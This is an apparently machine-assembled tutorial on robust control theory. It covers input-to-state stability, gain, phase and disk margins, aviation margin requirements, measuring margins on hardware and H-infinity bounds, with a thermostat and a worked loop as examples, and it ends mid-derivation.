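# Input-to-State Stability and Robust Control Margins: Guarantees Graded by Disturbance Size

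## What it means for a guarantee to be graded by disturbance size

Control theory studies how to make a system behave in a desired way by measuring and correcting what it does. Thermostats, cruise control, autopilots and power grids all depend on it. Much of the theory consists of proofs about mathematical models, and no model matches a real system exactly. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990) write in *Feedback Control Theory* that an engineer always takes a "leap of faith" in trusting a design to work on the real system.

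A graded guarantee bounds the loss of performance according to how far the assumptions are violated, and the bound goes to zero as the violation does. Control theorists have several tools for producing such guarantees. Stability margins measure how much error a system tolerates before it becomes unstable. The H-infinity norm is the largest amplification of a disturbance at any frequency, and the structured singular value handles several errors at once. Input-to-state stability (ISS) extends the idea to nonlinear systems.

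### A feedback loop and its model

A simple feedback system has a plant, which is the thing being controlled, a sensor that measures the plant's output, and a controller that turns the measurement into a correction. The correction changes the plant, which changes the next measurement, so the three form a closed loop. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) gives the example of a thermostat, which compares a building's temperature with the desired setting and switches the heating on or off according to the difference.

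A slightly smoother thermostat can carry the whole argument. Let x(k) be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm or too cold at minute k. This number is the state of the system, meaning the information about the past that one needs to predict the future. A heating and cooling unit changes the temperature by u(k) during the minute. Open windows, sunshine and visitors change it by a further w(k), so that

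x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k).

The controller removes a tenth of the deviation each minute: u(k) = −0.1 x(k). Putting this into the first equation gives the closed loop

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + w(k).

The term w in this equation is a disturbance, an outside signal that acts on the system. The nominal model, on which the design and its proof are based, is the same equation without w. When w is zero, the loop has an equilibrium at x = 0, meaning that once it reaches that state, it stays there.

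### Two kinds of guarantee

Under the nominal model, the deviation after k minutes is 0.9^k times the initial deviation, so the temperature converges to the setting if nothing disturbs the room. Strictly, this theorem does not apply to a room with a draught of even a hundredth of a degree per minute.

The same difficulty arises in reactive synthesis, a field of computer science in which an algorithm builds a program from a logical specification, usually "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the program satisfies these guarantees". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a flight control system built to handle fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the assumption is false, so the program may stop serving all planes without violating its specification. Ignoring the extra plane, or responding a little late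 to all of them, would be far better, but the specification doesn't distinguish these outcomes from a complete stop in service. A program can even satisfy the specification by causing the assumption to fail. The paper compares this to a coach who promises a win provided that no player gets injured, and then injures one of the team in the last few minutes.

One approach they review, robust synthesis, rests on the intuition that "a small assumption violation should also lead to only small guarantee violations". If reality misses the assumption by d, the system misses the desired property by at most g(d), where g(0) = 0 and g grows continuously from there. Rungger and Tabuada (2013), in *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, make this precise for systems that combine software with physical machinery. They measure disturbances on one scale and departures from the desired behaviour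 on another, and require that disturbances of size at most c never cause departures larger than a function of c. They also require that the effect of a sporadic disturbance fade with time. Some earlier definitions for discrete systems required only that the deviation be proportional to the disturbance, so a system could meet them even if the effect of a single fault never faded.

The room meets both requirements, and a few lines of algebra prove it. Running the equation forward two minutes gives x(2) = 0.81 x(0) + 0.9 w(0) + w(1). After k minutes,

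x(k) = 0.9^k x(0) + w(k−1) + 0.9 w(k−2) + 0.81 w(k−3) + …

with the sum ending at w(0). If no disturbance is larger than max|w|, the sum cannot exceed max|w| times 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, and that series adds up to 10. Hence

|x(k)| ≤ 0.9^k |x(0)| + 10 max|w|.

The starting error fades, and what remains is at most ten times the largest disturbance. A draught of 0.1 degrees per minute causes a deviation of at most one degree in the long run, and doubling the draught doubles that bound. No factor smaller than ten would work, because a steady draught pushes the deviation up until the unit's correction, a tenth of the deviation, equals the draught. The deviation from a single jolt shrinks to less than a tenth of its original size within 22 minutes.

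Sontag's *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior* points out that the state of every stable linear system is bounded by a fading term that depends on the initial state, plus a constant times the peak of the input. Nonlinear systems may have no such bound, as Sontag shows with the equation dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)u. When the input u is zero, the state decays to zero, but a constant input of 1 makes it blow up. Even the input 1/√(2t+2), which fades to zero, can make the state grow without limit, because the input multiplies the x² term, which can then overwhelm the stabilising −x term. Proving that a system is stable without disturbances therefore does not establish a graded guarantee. ISS rules out such behaviour by requiring the state to stay within a bound made up of a fading term set by the initial state and a term set by the largest disturbance.

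### Measuring size by peak, energy and frequency

The bound above measures the disturbance and the deviation by their peaks. The peak is a norm, a number that expresses the size of a whole signal. Another common norm is the square root of the signal's energy (the sum of its squared values). The gain of a system is the largest ratio of output size to input size, so it depends on the choice of norms.

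When the disturbance and the deviation are both measured by their peaks, the gain of a linear discrete-time system is the sum of the absolute values of its response to a single unit pulse. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese give this rule in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*. In the room example, the response is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which again gives a gain of 10. The disturbance that attains this gain has signs that match those of the pulse response in reverse order, so every past push adds to the present deviation.

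Other pairings of norms give different bounds, which Doyle and colleagues tabulate for linear systems in continuous time. The discrete versions use sums in place of integrals. If one knows only that the disturbance has energy norm 1, the peak deviation in the room is at most √(1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …), about 2.3. If one knows only that the disturbance's peak is 1, the energy of the deviation has no bound, because a steady draught holds the room off its setting forever and the squared deviations keep adding up. A steady draught also has infinite energy itself, so a guarantee that covers only disturbances of limited energy does not apply to it, however small the draught.

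A third way to describe a linear loop is by its frequency response. If the disturbance is a sine wave, then once the effect of the start has faded, the deviation is a sine wave of the same frequency with a different height and a shift in time. The ratio of heights at each frequency is the gain part of the response, and the shift is the phase. In the room, a constant disturbance comes out 10 times as large, one that takes an hour to complete a cycle comes out about 7.1 times as large, and one that changes sign every minute comes out at roughly half its size. Slow disturbances are therefore the main concern here. The largest ratio over all frequencies is 10, which is also the gain when both signals are measured by energy. It equals the peak gain in this simple loop, but in general the peak gain can be larger.

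### Disturbance and model error

So far the loop itself has been exactly as designed. Suppose now that the unit is weaker than its specification, and removes only 0.1 − e of the deviation each minute instead of 0.1. The real loop is

x(k+1) = (0.9 + e) x(k) + w(k).

The quantity e is a model error, a difference between the real system and the nominal model that changes how the loop responds. The same geometric series now sums to 1/(0.1 − e).

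| Model error e | Coefficient in the loop | Peak gain | Increase over nominal | Minutes for a jolt to fall below a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 0 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 11.1 | 1.1 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 | 10 | 45 |
| 0.09 | 0.99 | 100 | 90 | 230 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | no bound | no bound | never |

For a fixed model, the bound is proportional to the disturbance at every size, whether the draught is a hundredth of a degree or a hundred degrees. The increase in gain, however, grows faster than the model error. An error nine times as large, 0.09 instead of 0.01, raises the gain by 81 times as much. At e = 0.1 the unit does nothing, so each disturbance adds permanently to the last, and a steady draught warms or cools the room without limit. Beyond 0.1 the unit pushes the temperature the wrong way, and any deviation grows exponentially, even in still air. The guarantee is still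 graded by model error, since the increase in gain goes to zero with e, but only below the stability margin, which is the smallest model error of a stated kind that makes a stable loop unstable.

Doyle and colleagues build the distinction into their basic model of a plant, y = (P + Δ)u + n, where P is the nominal plant, u its input and y its output. The unknown signal n adds to the output, while the unknown Δ multiplies the input. In a closed loop the input depends on the output, so the error Δu affects the same input that produces it.

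One can watch this happen in the room. Write the real loop as the nominal one plus a lumped disturbance, e·x(k) + w(k). Suppose the room starts at its setting, and let X be the largest deviation that ever occurs. The lumped disturbance is at most eX + max|w|, and the nominal bound then gives

X ≤ 10 (eX + max|w|).

X appears on both sides. Solving for it gives X ≤ max|w|/(0.1 − e), the same answer as before, but this step is valid only if 10e is below 1. This is an instance of the small-gain condition, under which the product of the gains around a loop must be below 1 so that errors die out as they circulate.

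Combining model error and outside disturbances is nevertheless common. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on combining machine learning with control, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) collect both in a single term w and assume that w stays within a bounded set. For an outside disturbance, this is an assumption about the environment, but for a model error it is partly an assumption about the state, because the error e·x(k) stays small only while x(k) does, which is what has to be proved. Anyone judging a guarantee of this kind should check how the proof avoids this circularity.

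The size of a model error should be judged by how the feedback loop responds to it, because watching the plant on its own can mislead. Åström and Murray compare two plants, one with the transfer function 100/(s + 1) and one with two additional lags, each a fortieth as long as the main one. (A transfer function is a formula that encodes a linear system's frequency response.) The two respond almost identically to the same sudden input, but with the same simple feedback loop around each, the first is stable and the second is unstable. Åström and Murray also give a stable plant and an unstable one that behave almost identically in a feedback loop.

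### What a graded guarantee has to state

A bound such as "deviation at most ten times the disturbance" is incomplete as it stands. A usable guarantee has four parts.

1. The quantities and their measures. In the room these are the peak of w in degrees per minute, the peak of x in degrees, and the shortfall e in the unit's correction. Bloem and colleagues call the choice of measures the crux of the matter for software. For a rule that forbids something, one can count the steps at which the program breaks it. For a promise that something will eventually happen no such count exists, since at any moment the event may still be on its way.

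2. The bound itself, with its numbers. For errors e from 0 up to, but not including, 0.1, it is |x(k)| ≤ (0.9 + e)^k |x(0)| + max|w|/(0.1 − e). It pays to check that the bound really vanishes with the violation. Rungger and Tabuada also define a "practical" version of their property that adds a constant to the right-hand side. With such a constant, perfect compliance with the assumptions still leaves a possible loss, and the guarantee is graded only down to that floor.

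3. The region in which the bound holds. Part of it is the range of e. The other part concerns the state and the disturbance, and the linear equation hides it. Suppose the unit can change the temperature by at most 0.5 degrees per minute. Then the rule "remove a tenth of the deviation" works only up to 5 degrees. If the room starts within 5 degrees of its setting and the disturbance never exceeds 0.5, the deviation never leaves that range, and the bound stands. Schoellig and colleagues likewise state their stability properties as local ones, valid in a neighbourhood of the equilibrium unless they specify otherwise.

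4. What happens outside the region. With a steady disturbance of 0.6 the linear formula predicts a deviation of 6 degrees. In fact the unit reaches its limit at 5, the remaining 0.1 degrees per minute accumulates, and in this model the deviation grows for as long as the draught lasts. A disturbance one fifth larger has turned a cost of 5 degrees into an unlimited one. Had the designer added an alarm or a second heater that starts at 5 degrees, the answer would be different, and a reader of the guarantee needs to know which it is.

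Obtaining such a guarantee takes three steps. The first is to choose how to measure the disturbance, because a bound in the wrong norm may exclude the disturbance that the system will meet. The second is to compute the bound and the margin at which it stops holding. The third is to check for brittleness, since a loop can have a good calculated gain but a margin so thin that ordinary wear would eliminate it.

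Last, someone has to bound the real errors, which is the step where the mathematics helps least. The table shows that a margin of 0.1 is comfortable if the unit's shortfall is at most 0.01 and nearly worthless if it may be 0.09, but only measurements of the unit can determine which case applies. Doyle and colleagues want a model to cover every input-output pair the real system can produce, but they concede that no finite number of experiments can establish that it does.

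## Measuring the gain, phase and disk margins of a feedback loop

The shortfall e in the room's heating unit was a gain error because it multiplied the intended correction by f = 1 − 10e, and the room lost its stability when f fell to zero. The room also fails to settle if the unit is too strong. At f = 20, the unit removes twice the deviation each minute, so the room alternates forever between one degree too warm and one degree too cold. Delayed measurements can also cause instability. The room still settles if the controller uses temperature readings that are 15 minutes old, but at 16 minutes the swings grow.

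Those limits were easy to find because the room has only one state. For most loops an engineer finds them from the frequency response.

### Breaking the loop

If we cut the wire between the controller and the plant and send a sine wave of frequency ω into the plant, we can record the wave that comes back out of the controller. A complex number can represent the gain as its length and the phase as its angle. By convention, the loop response L(jω) leaves out the minus sign that makes feedback corrective, so the returning wave is −L times the wave that went in. If the plant has transfer function P and the controller K, then L = PK.

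Now rejoin the wire. If L = −1 at some frequency, the returning wave is identical to the one that set out, and the oscillation sustains itself without any input. To represent model error, multiply L by a complex number f, where f = 1 is the nominal model. If the loop is stable at f = 1 and f moves away gradually, stability can end only at a value for which

1 + f L(jω) = 0

at some frequency. Each margin measures how far f can move in some direction before that happens.

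1. For the gain margin, f is a positive real number. Find the frequencies at which L(jω) is real and negative, and compute f = −1/L at each. The nearest values above and below 1 are the upper and lower gain margins.

2. For the phase margin, f is a pure lag of angle φ, which leaves the size of L unchanged. Find the frequencies at which |L| = 1. The phase margin is the smallest extra lag that brings the angle of L to −180° at one of them.

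3. For the delay margin, f is a delay of τ seconds, which at frequency ω is a lag of ωτ radians. Divide the lag from step 2, in radians, by its frequency, and take the smallest result. A phase margin of 45° allows a delay of 0.79 seconds if |L| = 1 at 1 rad/s, but only 8 milliseconds if it does so at 100 rad/s.

Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, work through a loop with

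L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10).

Setting s = jω and solving 1 + fL = 0 for f gives

f = −1/L(jω) = 0.4(ω² − 1) − 0.04 jω(10 − ω²).

This is the exact error that destabilises the loop at frequency ω. It is real at ω = 0, where it equals −0.4, and at ω = √10 = 3.16 rad/s, where it equals 3.6. An error of −0.4 would require the plant to respond in the wrong direction, which engineers normally rule out. The upper gain margin is therefore 3.6, and there is no lower gain margin because the loop stays stable however far the gain drops. Engineers often quote gains in decibels, 20 log₁₀ of the factor, so 3.6 is about 11 dB.

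For the phase margin, the condition |f| = 1 becomes a cubic equation in x = ω²:

x³ + 80x² − 100x − 525 = 0.

Its only positive solution is x = 3.184, so ω = 1.78 rad/s. At this frequency, f = 0.874 − 0.487j, which is a lag of 29.1°, or 0.508 radians. Dividing the lag in radians by the frequency gives a delay margin of 0.285 seconds.

### The loss inside the margin

A loop close to its margin is stable, but it may perform badly. The sensitivity, S = 1/(1+L), and the complementary sensitivity, T = L/(1+L), describe how well it performs. A disturbance added to the plant's output appears there multiplied by S. A setpoint change reaches the output multiplied by T, and sensor noise reaches it multiplied by −T. S is called the sensitivity because it also determines the effect of small model errors. An error of 1% in L changes T by S percent.

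S and T always add up to 1, so they can't both be small at the same frequency. Designers usually make S small at low frequencies, where most disturbances are, and T small at high frequencies, where sensors are noisy and models are poor. Somewhere between these ranges, |S| normally rises above 1, and the loop amplifies disturbances.

The loop in the worked example has L = −1/3.6 at 3.16 rad/s. If the actual gain is g times the nominal gain, the sensitivity at that frequency is 1/(1 − g/3.6). Delay has a similar effect at 1.78 rad/s.

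| Gain factor g | Amplification at 3.16 rad/s | Added delay | Amplification at 1.78 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | none | 2.0 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 0.1 s | 3.0 |
| 2.7 | 4 | 0.2 s | 6.6 |
| 3.4 | 18 | 0.25 s | 16 |
| 3.6 | no bound | 0.285 s | no bound |

With g = 3.4 the loop is within 6% of the limit. It would pass any test that checks only for stability, but it amplifies some disturbances by a factor of 18. These figures are for single frequencies, so the worst amplification over all frequencies is at least as large.

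### Why separate margins mislead

The gain margin assumes that the phase is exactly right, and the phase margin assumes the same of the gain. Real plants differ from their models in both. For the worked loop, the formula for f gives the combinations that destabilise it:

| Frequency (rad/s) | Gain factor | Combined with a lag of |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.68 | 43° |
| 1.78 | 1.00 | 29.1° |
| 1.95 | 1.22 | 23° |
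| 2.50 | 2.13 | 10° |
| 3.16 | 3.60 | 0° |

The second and last rows are the classical margins, but the other rows are just as dangerous. A gain 22% too high, far below the 260% that the gain margin allows, cuts the tolerable delay from 0.285 seconds to about 0.21.

The dangerous combinations of gain and phase error for this loop lie roughly where the two margins would lead one to expect. Seiler and colleagues also give a loop, a ratio of two seventh-degree polynomials, for which the two margins are badly misleading. Its phase margin is 45°, and it tolerates gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1 when only the gain changes. But their formula gives |1 + L| of about 0.12 near 2.3 rad/s, so the loop amplifies disturbances at that frequency about eightfold even with a perfect model. A gain 10% too high combined with 4.8° of lag, a delay of about 36 milliseconds, makes it unstable.

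The Nyquist plot, which draws L(jω) as a curve in the complex plane, shows the problem. The gain margin depends on where the curve crosses the negative real axis, and the phase margin on where it crosses the circle of radius 1. Between these crossings, the curve can pass very close to the critical point −1 without affecting either margin.

Designers who shaped loops by hand rarely ran into this problem because their controllers had too few adjustable parameters to produce such a curve. Seiler and colleagues warn that an automated optimiser with many parameters can improve both the gain and phase margins while making the loop less tolerant of combined errors. Anyone who trains a controller, including a neural network, should therefore use a margin that covers gain and phase errors together.

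### The disk margin

The disk margin covers gain and phase errors that occur together. In place of a line of real gains or an arc of pure lags, it uses a whole region of complex values of f around 1:

f = (2 + (1−σ)δ) / (2 − (1+σ)δ), for every complex δ with |δ| < α.

The number α sets the size of the region, which in ordinary cases is a disk, and the skew σ sets the balance between gain increases and decreases. With σ = 0 the gain can rise and fall by the same factor, so α = 2/3 covers gains from 0.5 to 2 and phase lags or leads of up to 37°. A positive σ allows the gain to rise by a larger factor than it falls, and a negative σ does the reverse. Seiler and colleagues recommend σ = 0 when little is known about the likely errors.

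The disk margin is the largest α for which every f in the region leaves the loop stable. To find it, put the expression for f into 1 + fL = 0 and multiply out:

2(1 + L) = δ [(1+σ) − (1−σ)L].

Dividing by 2(1+L) turns the terms on the right into S and T, and replacing T by 1 − S leaves

1 = δ [S + (σ−1)/2].

At each frequency only one δ satisfies this equation, and its size is 1/|S(jω) + (σ−1)/2|. The smallest δ that destabilises the loop therefore belongs to the frequency at which |S + (σ−1)/2| is largest. That peak is an H-infinity norm, written ‖·‖∞, so

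disk margin = 1 / ‖S + (σ−1)/2‖∞.

No f in a smaller region can satisfy 1 + fL = 0, so the loop stays stable for every f in that region. The formula is exact because, at the peak frequency, the computed δ gives an f on the edge of the region, and this f makes the loop unstable.

Three values of σ are common, and each has a simple meaning. With σ = 1 the margin is 1/‖S‖∞, which is the shortest distance from the Nyquist plot to −1. With σ = −1 it is 1/‖T‖∞, and f is simply 1 + δ, so the margin limits the relative error in L. With σ = 0 it is the symmetric disk margin, the reciprocal of ‖(S−T)/2‖∞. For the worked loop they come to:

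| Skew σ | Peak value | Disk margin | Guaranteed gain range | Guaranteed phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.06 | 0.49 | 0.51 to 1.49 | 28.1° |
| 0 | 2.18 | 0.46 | 0.63 to 1.59 | 25.8° |
| 1 | 2.49 | 0.40 | 0.71 to 1.67 | 23.2° |

The last two columns give the gain errors that are safe when the phase is exact, and the phase errors that are safe when the gain is exact. These ranges are narrower than the classical margins of 3.6 and 29.1° because the disk can extend only to the nearest dangerous combination of gain and phase errors, even if larger errors would be safe in other directions. But the guarantee also covers simultaneous errors. For example, with σ = 0 and a gain 30% too high, a lag of up to 21° is still safe. The seventh-order loop has a weakness that the two classical margins missed, and its symmetric disk margin is only about 0.127, which guarantees gains from 0.88 to 1.14 and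 a phase of 7.3°.

The case σ = −1 also gives a graded guarantee. With f = 1 + δ, the denominator 1 + fL equals (1 + L)(1 + δT), so the sensitivity of the real loop is S/(1 + δT). If α is the disk margin 1/‖T‖∞ and the relative error never exceeds d, where d < α, then at every frequency

|S of the real loop| ≤ |S| / (1 − d/α).

An error half the size of the margin can at most double the amplification of any disturbance, and an error nine tenths the size of the margin can multiply it by up to ten. The room's peak gain, 1/(0.1 − e), has the same form. A designer who wants to lose no more than half the nominal performance therefore needs a margin at least twice the expected error.

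For the worked loop with σ = 0, the destabilising f is 1.128 − 0.483j. A complex constant has no direct physical counterpart, but Seiler and colleagues show how to build a stable linear filter that equals f at the critical frequency and stays within the disk at all others. An engineer can put this filter into a detailed nonlinear simulation to see how the real system might behave when the linear loop reaches its stability limit.

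### Comparing the margin with the model's error at each frequency

A single margin sets the same tolerance at all frequencies, although models are rarely equally accurate at all of them. Seiler and colleagues illustrate this with Seagate's measurements of many hard disk drives. The measured responses agree with the designers' simple model up to about 2 or 3 rad/s, on a frequency scale that Seagate normalised to protect its data. Above that, the drives differ from the model in both gain and phase. A phase margin of 45° might be enough for a controller that acts only below 2 or 3 rad/s, but it would be too small for a faster controller.

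The disk margin at a single frequency ω is 1/|S(jω) + (σ−1)/2|, and the loop's overall disk margin is the smallest of these values. For the worked loop with σ = 0, the margin is 0.87 at 1.5 rad/s, falls to 0.46 near 1.95, and recovers to 0.74 at 2.5 and 1.13 at 3.16. The designer can divide each unit's measured response by the model's response to get f for that unit at each frequency, then find the smallest disk at each frequency that covers all the units. If that disk is smaller than the margin at every frequency, the loop is stable for every unit in the sample. How well this result applies to other units depends on how the manufacturer chose the sample.

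A plot of the disk margin against frequency can also show a weakness that the phase margin doesn't capture. Seiler and colleagues give an example with a lightly damped vibration near 10 rad/s. The phase margin is measured only where |L| falls below 1, at about 0.7 rad/s. At the vibration frequency, |L| rises again to about 0.4, so the loop is still stable but the disk margin dips a second time. This second dip may be the more important one, because vibration frequencies and damping are hard to predict.

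### What aviation standards require

The customary requirement is a gain margin of 6 dB (a factor of 2) and a phase margin of 45°. The seventh-order loop meets both. In aviation, the two figures come from US military specifications for flight control systems. MIL-DTL-9490E replaced MIL-F-9490D, and AS94900, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, later replaced it, according to EverySpec's online library entry *MIL-DTL-9490E, Detail Specification* (2008). SAE International revised its standard in August 2018 as *AS94900A Vehicle Management Systems* (2018).

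According to Blanken, Lusardi and colleagues in *An Investigation of Rotorcraft Stability-Phase Margin Requirements in Hover*, the original AS94900 requires the familiar 45° phase margin and 6 dB gain margin in the worst flight condition. It also requires at least half of each margin when the main aerodynamic coefficients are wrong by up to 20%. This second requirement partly makes up for the weakness of measuring the two margins separately, because changing the coefficients alters gain and phase together. However, it covers only the errors that those coefficients can produce, which don't include an unmodelled delay.

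Blanken and colleagues describe the figures as historical rules of thumb that have little published data behind them and are probably conservative. To learn what happens below these figures, they had ten test pilots fly four simulated rotorcraft configurations in hover, each with four controllers that traded phase margin for faster gust rejection. In the roll axis of the smallest helicopter, the phase margin fell from 55.4° to 23.6° across the four controllers, while the frequency up to which the controller suppresses disturbances rose from 0.98 to 2.1 rad/s.

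For larger aircraft, the preliminary results favoured less phase margin and stronger gust rejection. But at phase margins of 20° to 23°, the pilots encountered objectionable oscillations, their own corrections tended to add to the motion, and they felt close to a "cliff" in handling. The study supports the view that 45° is not a sharp boundary and that about 20° is too little for a person to fly comfortably. Because it used simulated aircraft whose dynamics were known, apart from deliberate errors in one part of the controller, it doesn't show how much margin a real aircraft needs to allow for what its designers don't know.

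Civil rules are less specific. The binding US regulation for large aeroplanes, which CustomsMobile's *§ 25.629* reproduces, covers flutter and other instabilities in which the airflow and a flexible structure interact. It requires a proper margin of stability up to the design dive speed, the highest speed for which the aeroplane is designed, and forbids any large and rapid reduction in stability as the aeroplane approaches that speed.

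The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) recommends a gain margin of at least 6 dB and, separately, a phase margin of at least 60° in either direction for vibrations of the structure, with one feedback loop varied at a time. Both margins may decrease linearly to zero between the design dive speed and an outer boundary 15% faster, where the aeroplane need only be stable under the nominal model. Manufacturers may use other criteria if they justify them. The European guidance published with EASA's *CS 25.601 General* also tells manufacturers to prevent interaction between the controls and the structure, but its paragraph on automatic control systems gives no figures for gain or phase.

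US military practice has long required larger margins at higher frequencies, rising from 6 dB and 45° for the motion of the aircraft as a whole to 8 dB and 60° once the structure starts to flex. Models are less accurate at those frequencies, which is the same problem seen in the hard-disk data. Neither pair of margins guarantees stability when gain and phase errors occur together. A symmetric disk margin of 0.83 would guarantee at least 6 dB and 45° and would also protect against combined errors. The worked loop's disk margin is 0.46, well below that value.

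### Measuring margins on hardware

All these calculations need only the values of L at a range of frequencies, so engineers can use measurements instead of a formula. On a flying aircraft, they measure L with the loop closed, because cutting the loop would leave the aircraft without control.

They add a small sine wave r to the signal that travels from the controller to the plant. Let c be the signal just before that point and p = c + r the signal just after it. The plant and the controller together turn p into c = −Lp. It follows that

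L = −c/p and S = p/r.

Once the transient from switching on the sine wave has faded, the engineers record the amplitudes and phases of c and p, then repeat the measurement at each frequency in the range. The values of L then give the gain, phase and delay margins by the steps above. The largest ratio of p's amplitude to r's across all frequencies measured is ‖S‖∞, so its reciprocal is the disk margin for σ = 1. Neither calculation needs a model of the plant. In the worked example, a wave injected at 2 rad/s would be about 2.5 times as large at the plant's input, which means a disk margin of 0.40.

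If gusts and sensor noise are much larger than the injected wave, c and p become almost the same signal, and −c/p drifts towards the critical point, −1. A poor measurement can therefore make the loop look nearly unstable. The usual remedy is to average over many cycles and keep only the parts of c and p that stay synchronized with r. A larger r also helps, but it may drive the actuators to their limits, where the loop is no longer linear.

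The same limits restrict what engineers can conclude from a clean sweep, because a small wave measures the response to small motions. In a large gust, an actuator at its limit delivers only a fraction of the commanded correction, which acts roughly like a drop in gain. The worked loop would tolerate that drop, but the seventh-order loop, whose lower gain margin is 0.2, might oscillate once the actuator delivered less than about a fifth of the command. Engineers would miss this in a small-amplitude sweep unless they also checked the lower margin. Loose hinges and worn bearings matter most in very small motions. The FAA advises manufacturers to treat such free play as a variation in stiffness when they set limits on wear.

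If a sweep stops below the frequency of a structural vibration, or skips a narrow one between test frequencies, the computed peak of S will also be too low and the margin too high. For ground vibration tests of the whole aeroplane, the FAA recommends using enough force and a wide enough frequency range to excite every significant vibration, applying the force at several places at once if necessary. The FAA's gain and phase figures apply to the analysis, and the tests serve largely to check the model behind it.

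Another method is to raise the gain until the system begins to oscillate. This measures the upper gain margin directly, but only at the frequency where instability first occurs. It does not detect weaknesses at other frequencies or combinations of gain and phase lag that would also destabilize the system.

Finally, a sweep measures one unit in one condition on one day, with every other loop working correctly. Simultaneous errors in several loops can destabilise a system even if each loop has ample margins on its own, and testing for this requires the structured singular value. To account for differences between units, engineers have to measure many of them, as with the hard disks. To account for wear and later modifications, they have to repeat the sweep or set aside part of the margin in advance.

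## Bounding the worst-case amplification with the H-infinity norm

The disk margin is the reciprocal of an H-infinity norm, which is a peak over all frequencies. This norm also bounds how strongly a loop can amplify disturbances not specified in advance. Combined with an estimate of the possible model error at each frequency, it gives a graded guarantee that engineers can compute from measurements.

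### Peak frequency gain and worst-case energy gain

For a stable linear system with transfer function G, the H-infinity norm ‖G‖∞ is the largest value of |G(jω)| over all frequencies ω. If the system has several inputs and outputs, G(jω) is a matrix, and the norm uses its largest singular value (the largest factor by which it can stretch an input vector) instead of |G(jω)|. In the worked loop, S has norm 2.49 and T has norm 2.06, and the loop's disk margins are computed from these peaks.

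In the room, this number was also the gain with both signals measured by energy. Doyle and colleagues prove that the two are equal for every stable linear system. By Parseval's theorem, a signal's energy is the sum of the energies of its frequency components. A linear system multiplies each component by G(jω) and cannot move energy between frequencies, so neither a single component nor the whole signal can grow by more than a factor of ‖G‖∞. To show that no smaller bound works, they concentrate the input's energy in a narrow band around the peak frequency. As the band narrows, the ratio of output to input approaches ‖G‖∞. The worst disturbance for the worked loop is therefore a long burst at about 2 rad/s.

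The H-infinity norm also limits the ratio of root-mean-square output to root-mean-square disturbance. This limit applies to disturbances that never stop, including steady ones, which the energy bound does not cover.

Computing the norm by evaluating |G| on a grid of frequencies can give too low a value, because the grid can miss a sharp resonance. Doyle and colleagues set an exercise with G(s) = 1/(s² + 10⁻⁶s + 1), whose peak at 1 rad/s is one million. If the nearest grid point is 1.001 rad/s, the estimate is about 500. A safer method covers all frequencies at once, using the state-space form dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx. ‖G‖∞ is below 1 exactly when the matrix with rows (A, BB′) and (−C′C, −A′) has no eigenvalue on the imaginary axis. Applying the same test to G/γ shows whether the norm is below γ, so bisecting on γ twenty times narrows the range of possible values to about a millionth of its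 starting width.

### The small-gain theorem

George Zames proved the small-gain theorem in 1966. Suppose two stable systems with gains g and h form a loop, and a signal of size d enters it. After one trip around the loop the signal has size at most ghd, after two trips at most (gh)²d, and so on. If gh is below 1, the total is at most

d (1 + gh + (gh)² + …) = d / (1 − gh),

so the loop is stable and the bound shows how much it can amplify the signal. Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, writes the linear case as an identity: the inverse of 1 + P is the series 1 − P + P² − …, which converges when ‖P‖ is below 1 and then has norm at most 1/(1 − ‖P‖).

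The theorem uses only the sizes of the signals, not their phases, so its condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. For example, the worked loop is stable although |L| is 2.5 at low frequencies. Requiring |L| to stay below 1 would rule out most useful controllers, since feedback suppresses a disturbance strongly only where |L| is large. Robust control avoids this problem by applying the theorem to a different loop, with the unknown model error on one side and everything known on the other.

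### Describing the model error with a weight

Suppose the real plant is

P_real = P (1 + WΔ),

where P is the nominal plant, Δ is an unknown stable system with |Δ(jω)| ≤ 1 at every frequency, and W is a known transfer function called the weight. The relative error at frequency ω is then at most |W(jω)|, and its phase can be anything. The weight usually grows with frequency because models get worse. Where |W| reaches 1, the model is so poor that the real plant might not respond at all.

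To fit W to measurements, engineers first find the largest relative difference between the measured responses and the model at each frequency, as with the hard disks. They then fit a stable transfer function whose magnitude is at least this large at every frequency.

Adams, Dahdah and Forbes (2025) automate a version of this procedure in their open-source Python package, *dkpy*, which also handles several inputs and outputs. They demonstrate it on 40 variants of an aircraft's rudder and aileron actuators. They generated these variants from an error model they already had, so the example tests the fitting procedure but can't show how many real actuators one would have to measure.

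Physical knowledge is sometimes enough to bound a model's relative error. For a plant with an unknown delay of up to 0.1 seconds, Doyle and colleagues use W(s) = 0.21s/(0.1s + 1), which is at least as large as the relative error |exp(−jωτ) − 1| for every delay τ in that range. They also consider a plant whose gain k can be anywhere from 0.1 to 10. With a nominal gain of 5.05, the middle of the range, the relative error is at most 0.98. With a nominal gain of 1, which looks more natural, the error could reach 9. The choice of nominal model therefore affects how much a designer can prove.

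This description requires the real plant to have the same unstable poles as the nominal one. A pole is a value of s at which the transfer function becomes infinite, and a pole p with a positive real part makes the uncontrolled plant diverge like exp(pt). Doyle and colleagues list three other forms, each with its own stability test. K is the controller.

| Real plant | Kind of error | Stability test |
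|---|---|---|
| P(1 + WΔ) | Relative error in P | ‖WT‖∞ < 1 |
| P + WΔ | Absolute error in P | ‖WKS‖∞ < 1 |
| P/(1 + WΔP) | Absolute error in 1/P, such as uncertain damping | ‖WPS‖∞ < 1 |
| P/(1 + WΔ) | Relative error in 1/P | ‖WS‖∞ < 1 |

### From the stability test to a graded bound

The first test in the table follows from the factorisation already used for the disk margin, with WΔ in place of δ:

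1 + (1 + WΔ)L = (1 + L)(1 + WΔT).

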